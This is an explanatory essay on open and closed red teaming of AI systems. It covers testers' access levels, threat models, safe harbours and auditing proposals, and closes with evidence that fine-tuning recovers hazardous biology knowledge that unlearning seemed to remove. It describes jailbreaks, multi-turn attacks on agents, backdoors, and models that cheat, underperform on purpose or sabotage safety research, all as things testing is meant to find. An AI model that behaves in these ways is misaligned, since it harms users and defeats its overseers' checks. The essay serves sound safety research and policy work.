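# Open and closed red teaming of AI systems: scope, access and sensitive data

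## What open and closed testing mean

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find and report its faults. With artificial intelligence, it usually means trying to make a model do something it should not, such as reveal private data or give dangerous instructions. In open testing, many people take part, look for whatever they like, and see only what the public sees. In closed testing, a few vetted testers work through an agreed list of questions, with access that ordinary users lack. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about how much of each an AI system needs, partly because the words "open" and "closed" cover several differences at once.

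### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems as a real intruder would, and commercial computer security later took up the method. Red teaming was always also a way to challenge a group's own thinking. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares military red teams with the Devil's Advocate, whose job was to find flaws in a nominee's candidacy, and after 2001 the Pentagon trained officers to question their own side's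 assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI testers have kept the attacks but mostly dropped the questioning, which they think should begin before anyone builds the system.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in computer security. By August 2023, thousands of people were signing up to attack eight language models in a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that the White House co-hosted, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 US executive order that defined red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find faults in an AI system, often with the developer's help and under controlled conditions. The government has since rescinded the order,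 and no other definition has become standard.

A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, describes a penetration test as a search for exploitable weaknesses within set limits of time, resources and skill. In the standard method, testers start with full knowledge of the system, list its likely weaknesses, and then check which of them an attacker could use. A red team exercise tests the organisation as well as the system. The team imitates an adversary, may deceive staff by email or telephone, and assesses how well the defenders respond. Both kinds of test begin with rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may attack, how and when they may do so, and when they must stop.

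Much AI red teaming fits neither description. At DEF CON, participants typed prompts into chatbots, which CSET considered closer to stress testing than to hacking. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer-security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which security testers settle their targets and rules, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. AI testers may still agree on limits without reporting them, but they evidently do not feel obliged to report them.

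### Three choices behind two words

A test's organisers must decide how far to fix the questions in advance, how much access to give, and whom to let in. These decisions are separate, and real tests combine them in different ways. Open-ended testing has no fixed list of questions, and testers follow up whatever they find. Bounded testing keeps to targets, methods, times and questions that the parties have stated beforehand. Privileged access is any access to a model, or to its developer's information, that ordinary users do not have.

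At DEF CON, any attendee could sign up, but the organisers set the challenges, which ranged from getting a model to give a wrong answer in mathematics to extracting a fake credit card number. OpenAI has done roughly the reverse. It picks outside testers for their expertise, and Ahmad and colleagues write that in exploratory work these testers often get open-ended instructions and the freedom to test the model as they choose, in some cases on early versions without safety measures. The interface also affects how freely people test. They can explore in a chat window, while a form built for labelling data steers them towards set tasks.

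Testing by a crowd can also be closed. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) describes a Pentagon pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three language models. The testers were volunteers invited from within the military health system, and they tested two set uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. Officials counted over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases but declined to say much about what they were, so the count shows how much the exercise found but not how serious the problems were.

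Whether testing is open or closed is separate from whether a model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Attackers have complete access to an open-weight model's internals, and as Sinha and colleagues point out, its developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that have already been released. A company can still hire three people to run a strictly bounded test on an open-weight model, or invite the public to test a model whose weights it keeps private.

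### A hospital chatbot, tested twice

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about symptoms and medicines, book appointments and remember returning patients. It first asks 500 volunteers to use the public page for two weeks and report anything that worries them. Then it contracts four specialists for a month. They get the system prompt (the standing instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation), the logs of past conversations, and a switch that turns the safeguards off. Under their contract, they must find out whether an outsider can get at another patient's records and what dangerous drug advice the model would give if its filters failed.

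The volunteers bring a variety of languages and situations. One writes in Somali and gets a vaguer answer than an English speaker would. A carer asks whether she can crush her father's slow-release tablets into his yoghurt, and the chatbot tells her to go ahead, which could give him a day's dose at once. A tester's list of questions would be unlikely to include that one. But a volunteer who meets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to decline, or gave an answer that a separate filter then blocked. Nor can a volunteer tell whether a stranger's name in a reply came from the training data or the booking system, or whether the model made it up. And because the 500 volunteers are looking for problems, their results cannot show how often ordinary patients encounter them.

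The specialists can settle several of these points. They may find an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short, which would explain the missing warning about the tablets. From the logs they can count how many patients asked something similar and see what they were told. With the safeguards off, they can learn whether the model itself would give dangerous advice, in which case the hospital is relying entirely on its filters. They will not discover the weak Somali or the yoghurt unless one of the four happens to think of it and the contract allows them to pursue it. Ahmad and colleagues caution that a model without its safety measures does not represent the product that people will use, so the specialists must repeat each test with the safeguards on before they can say what a patient would see.

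Tests of medical chatbots have found many faults with far fewer than 500 people. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical staff tested several versions of ChatGPT on clinical cases. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate because of problems with safety, privacy, accuracy or bias. The participants were trying to cause failures, so this rate does not estimate the risk to a patient, and the models are now old. A more lasting result is that later models responded inappropriately in 21.5% of the cases where GPT-3.5 had responded appropriately. A hospital that updates its chatbot therefore cannot assume that the new version would pass the tests the old one passed, whoever ran them.

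### Three levels of access

A developer could give much more access than the specialists had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for third-party evaluators, meaning testers from an organisation other than the model's developer. The levels combine access to the model, information about it, and time.

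Model access may be black-box, where testers see only outputs; grey-box, where they see or change some of the internals; or white-box, where they see and change all of them. Each level includes everything in the level before it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Log-probabilities are the scores a model gives to each possible next piece of text. Activations are the numbers that pass through its network as it works, and gradients measure how a small change in any of its internal numbers would alter the result.

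| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: queries before release, versions from different stages of training, a version without harmlessness training, the model's written reasoning, filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the testers' own data, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | White-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the testers define, direct access to the filters |
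| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, the company's assertions about its own tests, the design and performance of safeguards | Settings for tools and data connections, a detailed account of the company's test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same minimum | More than 20 business days |

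The hospital's specialists have access close to AL1, which covers both the system prompt and the switched-off filters. Access can therefore be privileged and still be black-box. No level includes the logs of patients' conversations, probably because the scheme deals with dangerous capabilities in new models and not with products already in use. Charnock and colleagues label the information at AL1 "minimal", but this understates it, because AL1 includes details about safeguards that their own classification elsewhere counts as substantial.

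Charnock and colleagues based the scheme on their interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, and they concede that others may read the code differently. The 20 days also come from the code. Practice has fallen short of the code. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. By January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a model with closed weights.

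More of one dimension does not make up for a lack of another. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. A tester who had a complete inventory of the training data but only a chat window would still find one very hard to detect, and neither of the hospital's tests could reliably catch one. Similarly, a tester with only five days would have little use for a thousand pages of internal reports.

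### What a threat model rules out

How testers use their access depends on the threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses that matter, and the people and situations that might expose them. According to CSET, the threat model determines which attacks testers may try and which results count as harmful. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars gives them lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone persuading an employee to open the door gives them personnel files, because lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. If the team has the wrong equipment, it fails to get in and the bank concludes that it is safe.

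The hospital's contract defines the attacker as an outsider who wants other people's records, so testers count a refusal as a success. But if the user is a frightened patient with chest pain, a refusal may be the worst response the chatbot could give. Ten thousand more attempts to extract records would not expose this problem, because the testers would mark each refusal as a pass.

Software can unintentionally narrow a test in the same way. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that most of those that run tests send a fixed series of prompts through a fixed process. These tools are poorly suited to finding faults that emerge during a conversation.

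*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers state, among other things, the system under test, the threat model, the specific vulnerability they are looking for and how they will judge success. This is good advice for a bounded test, but in an open-ended one nobody can name the specific vulnerability yet, and the threat model is often just whatever a member of the public might do with the page.

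### Long-range threats

A long-range threat is a harm that no test plan has listed and that needs a long chain of steps or appears only over time. The hospital's chatbot remembers returning patients. A man with heart disease talks to it most evenings, and early on he mentions that he hates emergency departments. The chatbot stores this preference, and its replies become a little more reassuring each week. In the eleventh week he describes tightness in his chest, and the chatbot suggests he go to bed early. A reviewer would have passed any of the earlier replies on its own. Neither the volunteers, who stopped after two weeks, nor the specialists, who were looking for stolen records and dangerous drug advice, found the problem.

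Deliberate attacks can build up in the same gradual way. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that act through tools such as email and web browsers) against attacks spread over many exchanges. They found the agents highly susceptible, and defences designed for single exchanges unreliable. However, each of their 644 test cases started from a written harmful goal, so length alone does not put a threat beyond the reach of a bounded test. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a harder problem. An agent may carry out the same task differently each time, and the points at which an attacker could reach it depend on what it has done so far. So even a planner who lists every long chain of attack she can imagine cannot list the openings that will exist only once the task is under way.

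### Material that testers may come across

In a hospital, the most obvious sensitive data is personal. NIST warns that a penetration test may expose legally protected information to the testers, and the organisers of the Pentagon pilot had their clinicians invent cases instead of using patients' records. Charnock and colleagues note that test transcripts can contain hazardous technical details about particular pathogens or about gaps in a model's safeguards. With image generators, the evidence of a fault may be an illegal picture. CSET gives the example of an editing system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, and most countries make it a crime to create or keep a sexual image of a child at all. Testers may encounter state secrets when they work on classified systems, as the National Security Agency's first red teams did. Testing can also reveal company secrets,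 because an evaluator who sees log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

Different rules govern each kind of material. Some testers can also rely on a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who act in good faith and follow stated rules. The hospital's four specialists would sign terms before opening the logs, but a volunteer who is unexpectedly shown another patient's appointment may have agreed only to the website's conditions of use.

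## Three views on who should test, and how freely

The hospital controlled both of its tests. It invited the volunteers, wrote the specialists' contract and could decide what to do with the results. AI developers usually have the same control, and there are three views on whether they should. Some researchers want independent outsiders to test released systems however they see fit. Others prefer closed testing by vetted specialists. This second group includes auditors, who want more access, and developers, who want to give less. The most recent proposals would set testers' access and freedom in each case according to the risk.

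### Independent outsiders

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, made the case for outsiders that later reports have taken up. The 23 of them work on AI, security and law, and they wrote partly from their own experience of testing commercial models. They are concerned with systems that the public already uses, and with testers who may not have the developer's consent. Laid out as premises, the argument that they and their allies make runs roughly as follows:

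1. A developer cannot list harms it has not thought of, and its safety staff may be too few and too alike to represent users all over the world.
2. A large and varied group of people who can follow up whatever they notice will find more kinds of harm.
3. Testers whom a company chooses, pays or can shut out have reasons to go easy on it.
4. Therefore people whom the company did not choose should be able to test its systems, without a fixed list of questions and without fear of punishment.

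Organisers of public tests defend open instructions as a way to find harms they had not anticipated. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. It was a joint project of Data & Society, a research institute, and a non-profit that had helped host the DEF CON contest. An organiser whom the report calls Emily kept the structure loose so that people would "identify the kinds of harms we might not have considered yet". Another practitioner, Paras, had seen that testers given a list of harms tend to fall back on it and report problems in its categories, even when organisers encourage them to look beyond it. DEF CON gave its participants 21 categories of harm. One participant, a student from a small town in India, asked a model about the town and saw at once that the answer was too general to be informative,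 which a tester in California probably could not have done.

Open instructions also let testers decide for themselves what counts as harm. A company may recruit people in many countries because they differ about what is offensive, but it loses the benefit of those differences if it then gives them its own definition of harm. Paras still sees a use for lists, because they make sure that somebody checks each known danger. Singh and colleagues conclude that open instructions suit a search for unknown harms, while specific guidelines suit a check on known ones.

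The worry about dependence has several sources. Longpre and colleagues point to the conflict of interest when a company selects its own auditor. They also report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes, and that applicants without such contacts might never hear back. Contracts can also distort what testers report. Developers usually require paid testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, which let a company share unfinished models without worrying about leaks. But some testers interviewed by Singh and colleagues had decided not to tell the company about a safety problem that only it could fix, because they might later want to write about the problem publicly and did not want to break the agreement by doing so.

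Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made a broader complaint at a workshop in October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), she criticised a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She said this can bias the results and makes them hard to compare or apply elsewhere. She expects outside testers to bring more depth as well as more breadth.

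Fear of punishment affects how freely people test, because they need accounts that developers can close. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers' policies and found that the terms of service for popular systems prohibited much of the research they considered, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. When an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. To avoid such penalties, some researchers choose milder attacks or test with text when images would reveal more. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same people, reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. By then,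 more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

This evidence is mostly anecdotal, drawn largely from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. The researchers admit that it leaves out anyone the rules had already scared off. It shows that suspensions happened, but we can't use it to estimate how much useful research never took place.

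The argument also joins two claims that can be accepted separately. The premises about blind spots and variety support giving testers freedom to explore, while the premise about dependence supports making them independent. A company could hire a thousand very different people, give them no list to work from, and still control what they publish. Someone may therefore accept that developers have blind spots and still think developers should choose the testers.

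The argument also allows for giving outside testers more than a chat window. Longpre and colleagues complain that researchers who want to test systems used by millions of people rarely get the deep access that rigorous work needs. They propose that universities or non-profits decide which researchers get access, so that developers no longer have to judge their own critics. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role in giving researchers access to data about users of Meta's social media.

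### What auditors want to see

Auditors start with what nobody can learn by using a product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, for example if the company uses it internally or someone steals it. Public testing cannot reveal how well the company guards the model or who decided that it was safe. Even when a model is released, outsiders may not know the conditions under which the company tested it, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

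Brundage and colleagues think it would not be enough for companies to publish more. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and most people could not interpret them anyway. If the public needs to rely on facts that it cannot safely see, somebody trustworthy has to see them on its behalf and publish a conclusion. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and their computer systems to penetration testers on this basis.

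Brundage and colleagues would let auditors examine far more than the model, including the training process, the way a company divides its computing power and the records of its safety decisions. Auditors would also interview staff. If a document is too sensitive to hand over, part of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give and are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. On this scale, current audits reach the lowest level at best, so they all still rely to some extent on the company's honesty. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

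Auditors also worry about testers who depend on the companies they test. They propose rules on payment and employment, such as compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected, so an audit that starts out bounded could become more open-ended. Several contributors to the plan work at METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers and would have more work if companies adopted it.

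### What developers want to protect

Developers also favour specialists, but they would limit testing to a much smaller group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, set out its members' approach in August 2025. It argues that a developer's own teams know the system best, so outside tests can complement their work but not replace it. It also warns that testers may encounter training data, model weights or details of safeguards, all of which could cause harm if misused. The Forum adds that few people combine skill in testing AI with expert knowledge of, say, biological weapons, and that results from different testers are hard to compare because the field has no agreed technical standards.

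The Frontier Model Forum holds that an assessor should receive only the information the job requires, and should prove that it can keep secrets before receiving any. On this view, the company chooses when to bring in assessors and how deep their work should go, based on what seems most likely to produce useful results. Assessors may check the company's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of existing work may be enough.

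The forum does value what it calls open-ended assessment, but it uses the term narrowly to mean that the assessor picks the method. The company usually still picks the assessor, the date and the version of the model. Within those limits, the forum agrees with advocates of outside testing that independent methods can reveal risks that internal ones miss. It also accepts that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different people start probing the system, a claim close to the second premise of the case for outsiders.

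Auditors and developers disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Under the developers' rule, a tester must show why a particular document is necessary. That is reasonable when the question is narrow. Someone checking whether the hospital's chatbot leaks appointments does not need the minutes of the meeting that approved it. But the minutes might show that an engineer had warned about a different fault, and a tester who has never seen them cannot explain why they are necessary. The documents a tester needs depend on the question, so the rule works less well the more open-ended the test is. The auditors' alternative carries risks that are easier to overlook. Each time a developer shares another document, one more person could lose it, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them.

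### Access that follows the risk

Some proposals try to get past this stand-off by asking what could go wrong in a particular test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The task force drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and computer security, and Google supported the project.

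The task force disputes the assumption that black-box access is safe and white-box access is dangerous. Someone who can only ask a model questions may still collect enough answers to train a partial copy of it. A developer can reduce the danger of deep access with accounts that expire automatically or with secure enclaves, protected hardware in which testers can use a model without copying it. Because different kinds of access expose a company to different attacks, Hurel and colleagues conclude that it should match its protections to the threat instead of restricting everyone. They rated the risk of each type of access mainly by expert judgement, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

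Charnock and colleagues look instead at how much the model has changed. They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and AL2 for a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 might suit a step change, or a release decision that depends on the results of outside testing. They think leaks are unlikely, and note that wider access would also take up company staff's time. Other industries manage both problems with reading rooms, temporary accounts and a staff member who deals with auditors, and they think the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks. By the same reasoning, a hospital that had only reworded its chatbot's greeting could manage with light testing, but one that had switched to a much more powerful model should give its specialists more access.

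Matching access to risk is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it deals with access better than with testers' freedom to explore. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only the access their stated scope requires. A tester who wants to follow whatever turns up has no precise scope to state, and would presumably have to apply again after each unexpected finding. Unless the rules make reapplying quick, matching access to risk will favour bounded tests, even if nobody intends it to.

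It is also circular. Testing is supposed to measure, among other things, the size of a jump in capabilities, but somebody has to estimate that size beforehand to decide how deep the testing should go. Before release, only the developer is likely to have the information to do so. If the developer underestimates the model, outside testers will get shallow access, which is the least likely to reveal the mistake. Charnock and colleagues' other condition for AL3, that the release depends on the outside results, would help because applying it doesn't require guessing the model's abilities.

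### How companies combine the approaches

Developers draw on more than one of these views. At the workshop where Chowdhury spoke, Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, described three kinds of outside testing that the company uses. OpenAI commissions experts through its Red Teaming Network, announced in September 2023, to look for new risks and stress-test systems. It works with specialist bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, on particular subjects. It also supports independent research, including work at Stanford on evaluation methods. Ahmad argued that a company needs all three because the technology changes so quickly. She added that as the number of outside evaluators grows, it is hard to know which ones to trust, and on what.

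The network is a hybrid. It addresses the complaint about blind spots fairly well because experts from many fields take part, but it does less about dependence because OpenAI selects them. Their findings can become new standard tests, so an open-ended search can supply the questions for later bounded tests.

In its early work, Anthropic relied more on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for a fee. It paid them to "make the AI behave badly" and let them decide what counted as harmful. This freedom did not always produce variety. To finish more tasks, some workers wrote one template, which asked for an insult that began with a given letter and targeted a given group, and reused it with different letters and groups. For national security questions, Anthropic used handpicked experts instead and kept the details private.

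More recently, both companies have offered special access to people they have vetted. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, OpenAI verifies cybersecurity researchers' identities and then lets them use more permissive models. The programme is meant to speed up their work defending other systems, not to test the model itself, and Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic started a programme for vetted security teams in October 2026. Once a company has vetted someone, it can relax the limits on the model, which is how access matched to risk is meant to work. But the company still decides whom to trust, and Longpre and colleagues would object to that.

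### Testing for show

Some critics doubt that any of these arrangements achieves much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* examined six exercises from the early years of chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the DEF CON contest. Security theatre is protection that reassures people without making them safer. Most of the exercises had goals as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdsourced testers who were short of time kept returning to whatever was easy to provoke, so harder attacks may have gone untested. The organisers of only three exercises published examples of their findings, and only one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Someone who read that a company had red-teamed its model could therefore learn very little about how safe the model was.

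These cases are old, and the study could use only what companies had disclosed. The study acknowledges that developers may do effective work privately. It mainly criticizes those who use the phrase "red teaming" to answer every worry about safety, and it is persuasive as a criticism of public claims.

Majumdar and colleagues think the problem lies in what happens after testing. They consider testing merely performative unless the organisation records each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new problems. The last step is easy to skip. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google had tried to correct a bias towards white faces by adding diversity terms to users' requests, but the correction was also applied where it made no sense. A tester who had reported the original bias could have considered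 it fixed.

Testers often cannot tell whether a company has followed up on their work. One expert told Singh and colleagues that the developer had talked about using his team's prompts to update its safety filters, but he never learned whether it did. A student who took part in a public event at DEF CON liked the idea of more equal influence over AI, but feared that companies were using the event to improve their image and collect participants' data.

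Defenders of red teaming can accept most of this. Paras compared a red team to a rapid test for COVID-19, where a positive result very likely means you have the disease but a negative one doesn't rule it out. He said that nobody uses a red team to prove a system is safe, and that this requires a separate stage of measurement. On this view, companies are at fault when they present a clean result as proof, and testing is still worthwhile as long as somebody acts on the positive results. The critics' remedy also covers acting on results, since *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* would ask organisers, among other questions, who is in charge of fixing what testers find.

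The reply justifies red teaming only where findings lead to repairs, and open testing does not guarantee repairs. Thousands of people can attack a chatbot in public while its developer changes nothing. A private test may lead to thorough repairs, but outsiders cannot tell whether any were made. Auditors have an advantage because they could ask to see the record of what the company fixed.

### Where the views part

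The sharpest disagreement is over how much a list can cover. The Frontier Model Forum is mostly concerned with a few extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, and experts can write good questions about those. Singh and colleagues would also count a chatbot's ignorance of a small Indian town as a failure. Evidence about what wide searches find that bounded tests miss can reduce this disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also disagree about which harms are worth looking for.

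The dispute between auditors and developers is more factual. They disagree about whether deeper access changes the results enough to justify the risk of a leak. The developers' minimum level of access would look prudent if testers with full access to the internals mostly confirmed what others had found through a chat window, but reckless if those testers regularly found dangers that everyone else had missed. The likelihood of leaks matters just as much, and there is little evidence about it because companies disclose few incidents.

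People split differently over who should pay testers and who should choose them. Auditors believe that professional rules can make a paid, invited tester trustworthy. Longpre and colleagues think that some testers must be able to work without an invitation. A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues suggested that governments and charitable foundations should pay testers. This would remove the financial conflict but leave open who chooses the testers and what they may publish.

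Almost everyone agrees that riskier models should get more scrutiny, and developers say they already adjust the depth of outside testing to the danger. They disagree about who should judge the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's approach leaves that judgement to the company. Brundage and colleagues would have independent bodies set standards and check the auditors, while the RUSI task force wants developers, evaluators and policymakers to write a shared framework. Under any of these schemes, a model whose danger nobody has recognised will start with the lightest testing, unless outsiders are free to examine it anyway.

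## Does deeper access find more?

The case for giving testers more than a chat window depends partly on whether the extra access changes the results. Retraining a model has made the clearest difference, recovering dangerous knowledge that prompts barely reached. Reading a model's internals has a weaker record, and in the largest comparison so far it helped less than better prompting did. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models in which researchers had planted the faults or defences themselves, so it may not apply to the systems that companies sell.

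### What each kind of access adds

The hospital's volunteers could not tell whether a model that refused a question was able to answer it. Testing a version trained without refusals helps to settle this. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave such versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), along with partly and fully protected ones. The testers could build an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence.

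Raw reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can expose a model that cheats or underperforms on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and suggested that the model was probably not hiding its abilities. Testers do not always get this text. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. Comparisons between companies can therefore partly reflect what each company let the testers see.

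Fine-tuning can revive an ability that earlier training suppressed. Testers who can see a model's activations (its internal numbers) can build a probe, a simple detector that looks for signs of deception, for example, even when the model's words seem innocent. Someone who holds the weights can do all of this without the developer's help, but Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can also do white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

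Testers who know how a model was trained have a better idea of where to look. If a developer's filters had removed most hazardous chemistry in English but less of it in Russian, a tester who knew this would start in Russian. With access to internal test results, testers can see what the company has already tried and whether its findings conflict with theirs. A company may instead offer only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. That was useful to know, but METR had no way to check it.

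### How many tries a rare fault takes

Suppose the hospital's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 conversations about a certain drug. If a fault has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that *n* independent tries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

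The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. It therefore takes about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault with a probability of one in 10,000. If each of the hospital's 500 volunteers had ten conversations about the drug, together they would have a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Over a million such conversations, patients would get the dangerous answer about 100 times.

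By the same formula, if the testers find nothing in 5,000 tries, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/5,000, or about one in 1,700. Even that bound assumes that the tries are independent and resemble what patients ask. If volunteers copy each other's questions, 5,000 tries provide less evidence than 5,000 independent ones would.

Testers who know which output they fear can use output probabilities instead of most of these tries. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces of text, each calculated given the pieces before it. If the dangerous answer consisted of three pieces with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, its probability would be 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A tester with access to log-probabilities can supply the question and the answer together and get all three probabilities in a single pass through the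 model.

This shortcut measures the probability of one exact wording. "Two tablets every hour" and "two tablets hourly" are equally dangerous but have separate probabilities, so the probability of either sentence is only a minimum for the behaviour. A tester also has to think of the sentence before measuring it. Output probabilities therefore help a great deal in answering the questions a bounded test sets out, but they hardly help testers find an unforeseen fault like the crushed tablets in yoghurt.

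Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures. They measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each probability *p* to −ln(−ln *p*) and fitted a straight line through the ten highest values, which rise roughly in step with the logarithm of the number of questions. They extended the line to forecast the risk at 90,000 questions from a test of 900, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, an unlucky choice of test questions can make the forecast inaccurate. The method also assumes that real users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers.

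Testers who don't know the worst question to ask can search for it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes importance sampling, in which testers draw more of the inputs most likely to cause a particular output, then correct their estimate for the oversampling. This method, too, requires them to specify the output beforehand.

### Retraining and suppressed knowledge

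Advocates of deeper access had already made the general case for it by 2024, when outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that white-box access would allow stronger attacks, closer study of how a model works, and fine-tuning. They also argued that documents, code and internal test results would help auditors examine how the company had built the system and choose better tests. They wanted auditors to state what access they had, because readers need to know that to interpret a clean result.

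Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this case in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge, to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved versions at several stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

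The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that some of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

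Fine-tuning showed that most of the knowledge remained after representation rerouting, although a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that it had been removed. The attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, which is probably too little to teach a model the subject from scratch. Models trained with tamper attack resistance held up best, but they often had trouble writing fluently, which would make them hard to sell.

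Che and colleagues also tried a private prompt attack from UK AISI that most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, a slightly weaker result.

For an open-weight model, the fine-tuning score directly measures risk, because anyone can retrain a copy. For a closed model, most attackers can only send prompts, so the score overstates what they can do today, but it is still a useful cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. However, all 65 models derived from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered tampering attacks and defences into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the comparison on other models.

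### Searching for planted faults

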